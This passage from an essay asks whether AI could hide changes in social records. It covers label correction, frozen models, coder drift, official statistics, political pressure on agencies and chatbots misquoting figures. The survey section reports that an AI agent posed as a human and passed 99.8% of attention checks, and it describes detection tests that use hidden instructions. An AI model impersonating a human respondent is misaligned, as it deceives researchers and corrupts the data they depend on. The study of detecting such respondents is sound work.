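The correction also makes some real changes harder to establish. Baumann and colleagues found that such methods brought false findings down to the expected rate but increased the share of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. An uncorrected model's results can look precise because it has coded 100,000 articles, and the correction removes that false precision. With only 100 human labels and no model, false findings occurred about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers simply mixed human and model labels. But a method that often misses real differences could delay the detection of a slow change,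 as the weak version of the hidden-drift argument predicts.

Simulated surveys also need real respondents. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) reuses answers that Bisbee and colleagues collected from ChatGPT. Treating them as real answers from 2020 gave margins of error that included the true survey average in only 3% of cases. The paper instead measures how far simulated answers missed the real ones in 2016 and allows for similar errors in 2020. This works only if the errors stay similar, and instrument drift could change them. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) takes the safer approach of correcting predictions with answers from a random sample of people from the survey itself.

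None of these corrections removes the effect of AI-written text. If a chatbot has made an abstract sound more enthusiastic, a human coder will also find it enthusiastic. The corrected figure would accurately describe the tone of the abstracts but not how enthusiastic the scientists were.

### Frozen models and overlap periods

Researchers can prevent silent updates by saving and using their own copy of an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend storing the weights in a permanent archive alongside the paper. Relying on a website that hosts open models isn't enough. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models in its study were no longer available in August 2026, including a version of Gemma 3, whose weights Google has published. Researchers also need to save the prompt, settings and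 software, since changing any of them can change the labels.

Freezing a model keeps it from changing, but the language it measures still changes. A model whose training stopped in 2020 may not recognize an insult coined in 2024, so it would miss some of the hostility in later articles. In the earlier test on historical weather reports, models' errors also varied with the date of the source, even though each model stayed the same. Researchers therefore still need fresh hand-coded samples when they use a frozen model.

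Researchers will eventually want to replace their model with a better one. To keep the results comparable over time, they can run both models on the same articles during an overlap period. If the old model labels 30% of the 2026 articles as hostile and the new one labels 36%, the 6-point difference comes from the models, not from a change in the newspapers. The overlap doesn't show which model is right, however, and the difference may be larger or smaller for articles from other years.

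Small errors also build up when researchers join many models in a chain. Suppose they replace the model every 18 months for 30 years, making 20 links, and each link has an independent standard error of 1 point. The comparison between the first and last years would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. If every link were also half a point too low, the measured change would be biased downward by 10 points. It is better to run each new model on the whole archive and compare all the years by the same measure, as the council in the earlier example could do with its transcripts. This requires the original texts, so keeping the articles matters more than keeping the old scores.

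### Do human coders drift too?

We trust the correction because it relies on hand-coding, but people's standards also change. In 2018 David Levari and colleagues showed people a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. As the researchers made blue dots rarer, people began calling some of the purple ones blue. The same thing happened when people judged whether faces looked threatening or research proposals were unethical. It happened with the dots even when the researchers warned people about it and paid them to resist.

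A human coder who reads newspapers for years could drift in the same way. If hostile articles became rare, the coder might start counting merely sarcastic ones as hostile, and the records would understate the decline. This error would hide change, as the hidden-drift argument requires, without involving AI.

People also disagree at any given time. In *Beyond frequency measures* (2026), experts and language models judged how the meanings of scientific terms had changed, and the experts agreed with one another no more often than they agreed with the models. On a task like that, an average of several coders is a better reference than any one person, and a correction can only bring the model into line with the coders' shared judgment.

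Researchers can control for drift in human coders' standards by giving the same coders articles from 2020 and 2026 in random order, with the dates removed. The coders then apply roughly the same 2026 standard to both years, although a mention of a former mayor may reveal when an article was written. If the researchers also have the codes that people gave the 2020 articles at the time, they can compare them with the new codes to see how much people's idea of a hostile article has changed.

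## How well official statistics and institutional records are insulated

A public agency's figures revealed the error in Google's flu estimates because the agency got its data from doctors and laboratories. Public agencies also publish the baselines for prices, jobs, crime and deaths. If those figures stay independent of AI systems, a town could use them to discover that chatbots had misinformed everyone in it. The hidden-drift argument holds for these subjects only if something goes wrong between the household that answers a survey and the person who reads the result.

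### What protects official figures

Official statistics are figures that public statistical agencies produce under published methods and rules of independence. European statisticians adopted a list of principles for them in 1991 (UN Statistics Division, *The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*), and countries worldwide endorsed it in the UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014). Under these principles, agencies should publish impartially, choose their methods on professional grounds, and explain their sources. They may also publicly object when someone misuses a figure.

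The principles don't bind governments, so insulation depends largely on national law. In the UK, a 2007 act made the statistics authority answerable to Parliament instead of ministers. The authority's regulator enforces a code of practice built on trustworthiness, quality and value, which *Think TQV* (2026) presents as a defence against misinformation. In the US, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has a four-year term, but the president can end it early.

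Two technical habits matter as much as the law. Agencies draw probability samples, in which every household has a known chance of selection and nobody can volunteer. They also keep their old estimates when they revise them. For example, BLS first reported that US employers added 147,000 jobs in June 2025 and later revised the figure down to 14,000. Historians need the later number as the better estimate of what happened and the earlier one as a record of what people believed at the time.

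### Changing a method without losing the baseline

The US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. By the 1980s, some of its questions were out of date. Interviewers asked anyone who seemed to be a homemaker whether they had been "keeping house or something else", which could miss paid work. The word "layoff" had once meant a temporary break before the employer called people back, but most people now used it for losing a job permanently, so their answers to the same question had a different meaning.

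A new questionnaire for the Current Population Survey took effect in January 1994. *Revisions in the Current Population Survey Effective January 1994*, by Cohany, Polivka and Rothgeb, compares estimates from the old and new procedures. To measure the effect in advance, the government asked the new questions in a separate sample of 12,000 households from July 1992 to December 1993, while the main survey continued with the old ones. Based on the results, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the new method to raise the unemployment rate by 0.45 percentage points.

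*The CPS after the Redesign* (Polivka and Miller 1998) showed that this estimate was mostly wrong. When the CPS switched to the new method, the parallel survey switched to the old one and continued until May 1994. If the new questions had been raising the rate, the parallel survey should then have given a lower rate than the CPS. It still gave a higher one, so something else about the parallel survey must have been raising its rate.

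Let *p* be the amount by which the parallel survey raised the rate under either method, and *n* the effect of the new method. The gap between the parallel survey and the CPS was then:

before the switch: *p* + *n*

after the switch: *p* − *n*

Half the sum of the two gaps gives *p*, and half the difference gives *n*. Polivka and Miller used a fuller statistical model based on the same idea and put *p* at 0.41 points and *n* at 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. Separate calculations from payroll and unemployment insurance data also put the new method's effect at about 0.08. Supervisors suggested that the parallel survey's rate was higher because its interviewers had fewer households each, which left more time to pursue people who hadn't answered.

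Without the switch, analysts would have raised the 1993 rate from 6.8% to about 7.3% to make it comparable with later years, and the fall that followed would have looked about 0.4 points too large.

The overall unemployment rate stayed comparable after the redesign, but the rates for some groups did not. Among men aged 65 or older, the new method raised measured unemployment by 69%, which would turn the 3.2% recorded in 1993 into about 5.4%. BLS didn't adjust its published figures for the redesign, so anyone comparing 1993 with 1995 has to make the correction. A chatbot that copied both figures from the official tables could report a surge in unemployment among older men that came from the change in the questionnaire.

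### Who answers the surveys

Falling response rates, which have little to do with AI, are a more serious threat to these surveys. In the UK, the share of households that answered the Labour Force Survey fell from nearly half in 2013 to less than a fifth in 2023, and the Office for National Statistics (ONS) suspended the estimates for several months. The CPS response rate fell from about 90% to below 70% over roughly the same period.

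Falling survey response rates can create a false trend. Suppose that in both 2019 and 2026, 900 people in a town have jobs and 100 are looking for one. In 2019, half of each group answers an employment survey, so measured unemployment is 10%. In 2026, 20% of workers answer but only 15% of jobseekers do. The survey reaches 180 workers and 15 jobseekers, so unemployment seems to have fallen to 7.7%. If payroll records show that 900 people have jobs, statisticians can reweight the two groups and recover the 10% figure.

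ONS has begun to test a correction of this kind. *Building a clearer picture of the labour market* (McKeown and Ayoubkhani, 2026) describes early research that links survey answers to tax records on employees' pay to find out how the fall in survey response and its later recovery affected the estimates. Meanwhile, McKeown and Ayoubkhani advise people to use administrative data as well when judging changes in employment.

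Improving a survey can also distort a trend. In October, EconoTimes' *UK Survey Improvements Likely Raised Employment Growth Estimates Temporarily* (2026) reported that the number of employees had risen by 314,000 over the year according to the survey, but fallen by 92,000 according to payroll records. ONS said that improvements to the survey had probably raised the growth estimates. In *We don’t know how many people are unemployed* (2026), the Labour MP Chris Curtis complains that ministers may be getting blame or credit for changes that never happened. The measurement did fail, but the failure was public because the two records disagreed and ONS gave a likely explanation.

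A newer problem is that AI can answer surveys. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that posed as a person and passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, the trick questions researchers use to catch careless or automated answers. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human.

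AI can pass as a survey respondent, but this doesn't show how often it does. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of AI on seven platforms. The researchers first tried 12 tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that people rarely failed but AI agents often failed. One looked for unnatural typing, and another hid instructions in text that only a machine would read. Only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed at least one of the five. On the platforms, the share ranged from 6% at Prolific to 41% at Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some of those failures may have come from people who pasted in answers or looked them up.

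Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a less alarming study, in which fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies looked machine-written, compared with around 16% at Mechanical Turk. Prolific, which sells access to survey participants, funded the study and supplied the detector. Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the detector. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), who include a Prolific employee, argue that Westwood and others overstate the danger by treating different risks as one. Zhang and colleagues' independent figures broadly support both sides, since some platforms look fairly clean and one looks very bad.

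Official household surveys are much less exposed to AI respondents than online panels are, because the agency chooses the addresses. Someone can try to add 50 AI respondents to an online panel by opening 50 accounts, but adding them to the Current Population Survey (CPS) would require control of 50 homes that the government had picked. The CPS also begins each household's four-month run of interviews with a personal visit. Online questionnaires weaken this protection somewhat, because a chosen household could have a chatbot fill in its form, but that would affect only that household's answers.

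### AI inside the agencies

Agencies also must sort what people tell them into categories. A worker may write "I fix lifts", and someone must decide which official occupation that is. In 2014, BLS began using machine-learning models for some of this work in its survey of workplace injuries. Employers describe each injury in a few sentences, and the models assign codes for the job, the injury and its cause. By the end of the decade, the models assigned most of these codes.

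BLS checked the model by having experts independently code a sample of cases, then comparing their answers with those of the model and its regular staff. The model made fewer errors than the staff. It gives each code a confidence score, and cases below a set threshold go to a person. Other agencies use similar classifiers to sort the thousands of products in supermarket price data. These are mostly small, single-task models that the agency controls, and they don't change overnight as a chatbot can. In 2025, ONS told a member of the public that it wasn't using generative AI in live statistical production, though it was exploring the possibility.

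A model trained on past codes may still be slow to recognize something new. Suppose 2,000 workers in a region move into an occupation that barely existed when the model was trained, and the model assigns half of them to an older one. The official table will show growth of 1,000 workers in the new occupation instead of 2,000. This error would hide change as the hidden-drift argument describes. Fresh hand-coded samples each year would reveal it, as they would for newspaper articles, if agencies short of money keep paying for them.

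### Political pressure in the United States

On 1 August 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported weak job growth for July and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. That day, President Trump fired the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, claiming she had manipulated the figures. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, notes that Trump gave no evidence.

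White House officials also cited the size of the revisions as a reason for new leadership. The complaint is partly fair, because large revisions make first estimates less useful. But these revisions happen mainly because many employers reply late. Career staff also complete the estimates before the commissioner sees them.

A year later there was still no sign of manipulation. Under an acting head, BLS kept publishing figures that embarrassed the government, including months of job losses and a jump in inflation. On 7 August 2026, the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a BLS economist since 2015, as commissioner. That morning, BLS had published its largest downward revisions since those before McEntarfer's dismissal. Matsumoto promised that career staff would approve any change in method and that BLS would announce it in advance.

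The greater damage has come from lost capacity. More than a third of senior posts at BLS were vacant at the start of 2026. The agency has cut the sample for its consumer price index and stopped calculating about 350 producer price indexes. During the 43-day government shutdown in 2025, it couldn't collect the October household survey, so it published no US unemployment rate for that month, the first time it had missed one. If someone asks a chatbot in 2050 for that month's rate, the correct answer will be that none was published. Former commissioner Erica Groshen worries that a plan to remove job protections from about 50,000 federal employees could include the people who compile the figures.

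Other agencies removed data outright. In January 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to recognize only two sexes and to take down material promoting "gender ideology". Agencies removed thousands of web pages, including results from a long-running health survey of teenagers. Doctors sued, and in February a judge ordered health agencies to restore pages that the plaintiffs relied on. Some of the restored pages carried a notice disavowing their content.

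Less noticeable edits could mislead more people. Janet Freilich and Aaron Kesselheim examined 232 federal health datasets that agencies had modified in early 2025 and found substantial changes to 114 of them, mostly replacing "gender" with "sex". The agencies disclosed the change for only 15 of the 114. Someone comparing two years of a survey could now think it had asked about sex in both when it had asked about gender. Freilich and Kesselheim could identify the changes because copies of the data were held outside the government.

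In September 2025 the Department of Agriculture ended its yearly survey of food insecurity, which dated from the 1990s, calling it redundant, costly and politicized. Critics replied that the survey would have shown the effects of recent cuts to food aid. Ending a survey is easier than falsifying its results, which would require hundreds of statisticians to keep a secret. It also leaves a permanent gap, because later administrations can't go back and collect the data for 2026.

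### How Argentina's false inflation figures came to light

Argentina's government falsified its inflation statistics. In early 2007 it replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index, and reported inflation soon fell well below the actual rise in shop prices. The economist Alberto Cavallo built an independent index from supermarket prices he collected online every day. From late 2007 to early 2011, his index rose by roughly 20% a year, while the official index rose by about 8%.

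Differences of that size compound quickly. Over five years, prices rise 47% at 8% annual inflation and 149% at 20%. If a pensioner's income had kept pace with the official index, that income would have lost about 40% of its buying power.

The online prices came from large supermarkets and left out most services, so they might have been unrepresentative. To check, Cavallo built the same kind of index for Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, where it followed official inflation fairly closely. A fault in the method was therefore unlikely to explain the gap in Argentina.

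Others had also noticed that Argentina's official inflation figures were too low. Staff at the statistical institute protested, some provinces kept their own indexes, and private economists published estimates until the government fined them. Opposition members of Congress, whom the government couldn't easily fine, then published an average of the private estimates. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) censured Argentina in 2013. Cavallo and colleagues later surveyed Argentines and found that people adjusted the official figures upwards rather than accepting or ignoring them.

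The case is strong evidence that outsiders can quickly detect a corrupted record, but correcting it took much longer. The falsification lasted until a new government took office in December 2015, and the institute had to stop publishing the index for several months while rebuilding it. It now warns people to treat its figures for 2007 to 2015 with caution. Those figures remain in old tables and articles, where a chatbot can find them without the warning.

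The false figures were also easier to detect because they measured prices. Millions of people bought food every week, and a program could read the prices on supermarket websites. If the government had falsified a measure of politeness, no one could have checked it this way.

Institutions can also distort records of their own work without being ordered to. In 2014 the UK statistics authority withdrew its quality mark from police crime figures, and inspectors estimated that police in England and Wales had failed to record 19% of the crimes people reported. Burglary figures could be checked against a household survey that asks people about crimes whether or not they told the police. If police officers and council clerks now let AI draft their reports and minutes, the survey will still provide a check on burglary figures, but there is no similar check on how minutes convey the tone of a council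 debate.

### Whether chatbots quote official figures correctly

Even perfect statistics do little for someone who is given the wrong figures. In a small test, statisticians at the IMF asked ChatGPT 25 times for the growth rates of seven large economies from 2018 to 2025, as given in the IMF's published outlook, which anyone can download. Conversable Economist's *StatGPT* (2026) reports that the answers were correct 34% of the time when the testers repeated the request in one conversation and 17% of the time in separate conversations. Loading the publication into ChatGPT didn't help, and accuracy was 14%.

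The Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) describes a June 2025 test that asked several systems how much the UK economy grew in each quarter of 1973.

| Source | First quarter | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Gemini | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Copilot, first attempt | 5.3% | 0.5% | −0.7% | −0.1% |
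| Perplexity, one attempt | 1.7% | 2.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

Copilot's first answer was close, and it was correct when the testers asked again. Perplexity gave different figures each time, and the ones in the table show steady growth in a year that ended in decline. The ONS had added to the confusion by revising the figures for two of the quarters and leaving different versions on its site. Copilot's first answer may therefore have been partly an old official figure, which is better than an invented one but still can't be reliably compared with a newer one.

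Models recall some statistical series much more accurately than others. The older Claude Sonnet 3.5 could recall US unemployment and consumer prices fairly accurately back to the Second World War, but did far worse on GDP growth. Accuracy varies even more by country. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models the same 100 questions about population and health in Nigeria, the UK and the US, without letting them search. The three strongest scored 66% to 79% on the UK and the US, but none of the eight scored above 31% on Nigeria.

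Missing knowledge lowered the models' scores more than the language of the question did. Asking in Yorùbá instead of English lowered scores on the Nigerian questions by an average of 9 points, while asking in English about Nigeria instead of the UK or US lowered scores by 30. In a wider test of all 54 African countries, the best model scored 98% on politics and 96% on culture but only 26% on statistics. A fluent, well-informed answer about Nigerian politics could therefore lead someone to trust a birth rate that the model has made up.

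Letting the system fetch the data helps, but less than one might hope. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write programs to answer 30 questions using live figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Each question named the right dataset.

| What the model received | Exactly right | Wrong among programs that ran |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 27.8% | 64.8% |
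| The question and a guide to the dataset's codes | 51.1% | 33.3% |
| The same guide and up to three attempts | 76.7% | 20.7% |

Without the guide, programs most often selected the wrong slice of the data, for example total population instead of the labour force. This would produce a real Eurostat number, but not the one requested. Telling the model between attempts what had gone wrong made it no more accurate than letting it try again without feedback. Necula turned off the model's extended reasoning, so it may be capable of better results.

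The IMF's remedy uses a language model only to write the query and takes the number directly from the agency. *StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026) promises the exact published figure every time. This would end invented statistics, but Necula's results show why it can't guarantee the right figure. Agencies can reduce the risk of a wrong one by providing machine-readable descriptions of each series, including any break in method. The OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) adds that agencies should monitor how others reformulate their figures after publication. Nobody outside a chatbot company can see most of its chatbot's conversations, however, so agencies would have to question the chatbots themselves and track the answers.

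### What no agency measures

Official protection covers only what agencies count, and much of what people mean by "normal" lies outside it.

| Subject | Regular record outside AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Registration of every death | The recorded cause is partly a judgement |
| Prices | Monthly official collection, and prices in shops | Shrinking samples and political pressure |
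| Burglary | Police records and a household survey | Changes in what police record, and few survey cases in any one town |
| Trust in strangers | Academic surveys that repeat one broad question | Little detail about everyday dealings |
| Manners, and what counts as acceptable | Scattered polls, letters, newspapers and recordings | No continuous series |

Deaths are among the hardest things to hide. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, Puerto Rico's official toll was 64. Researchers compared all the deaths registered in the following months with the number expected in normal times, and the government accepted their estimate of 2,975. The death registrations were reliable enough to correct the official toll, which had attributed too few deaths to the hurricane.

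The General Social Survey has asked Americans since 1972 whether most people can be trusted, and the share who agree fell from 46% that year to 34% in 2018. It is a probability survey, so AI agents can't enrol themselves in it. But it doesn't measure local forms of trust, such as whether a town's shopkeepers still let regular customers pay the following week.

Researchers who study what people find acceptable often use cheap online surveys, where AI respondents are most likely to appear. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed responses that failed the AI tests, the Mechanical Turk average dropped to 1.22, no longer clearly different from the in-person result. Someone comparing an online survey from 2020 with one from 2026 could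 have mistaken the removed responses for a change in public morals.

The other common source is text, and AI may now be involved both in writing it and in coding it for analysis. AI could therefore simultaneously affect the surveys, documents and tools used to study manners and everyday norms, and no agency publishes a figure to check them against. A town can still create its own baseline. It could record this year's council debates, have a panel of residents score a random sample for courtesy, and deposit the recordings and scores in the county archive.
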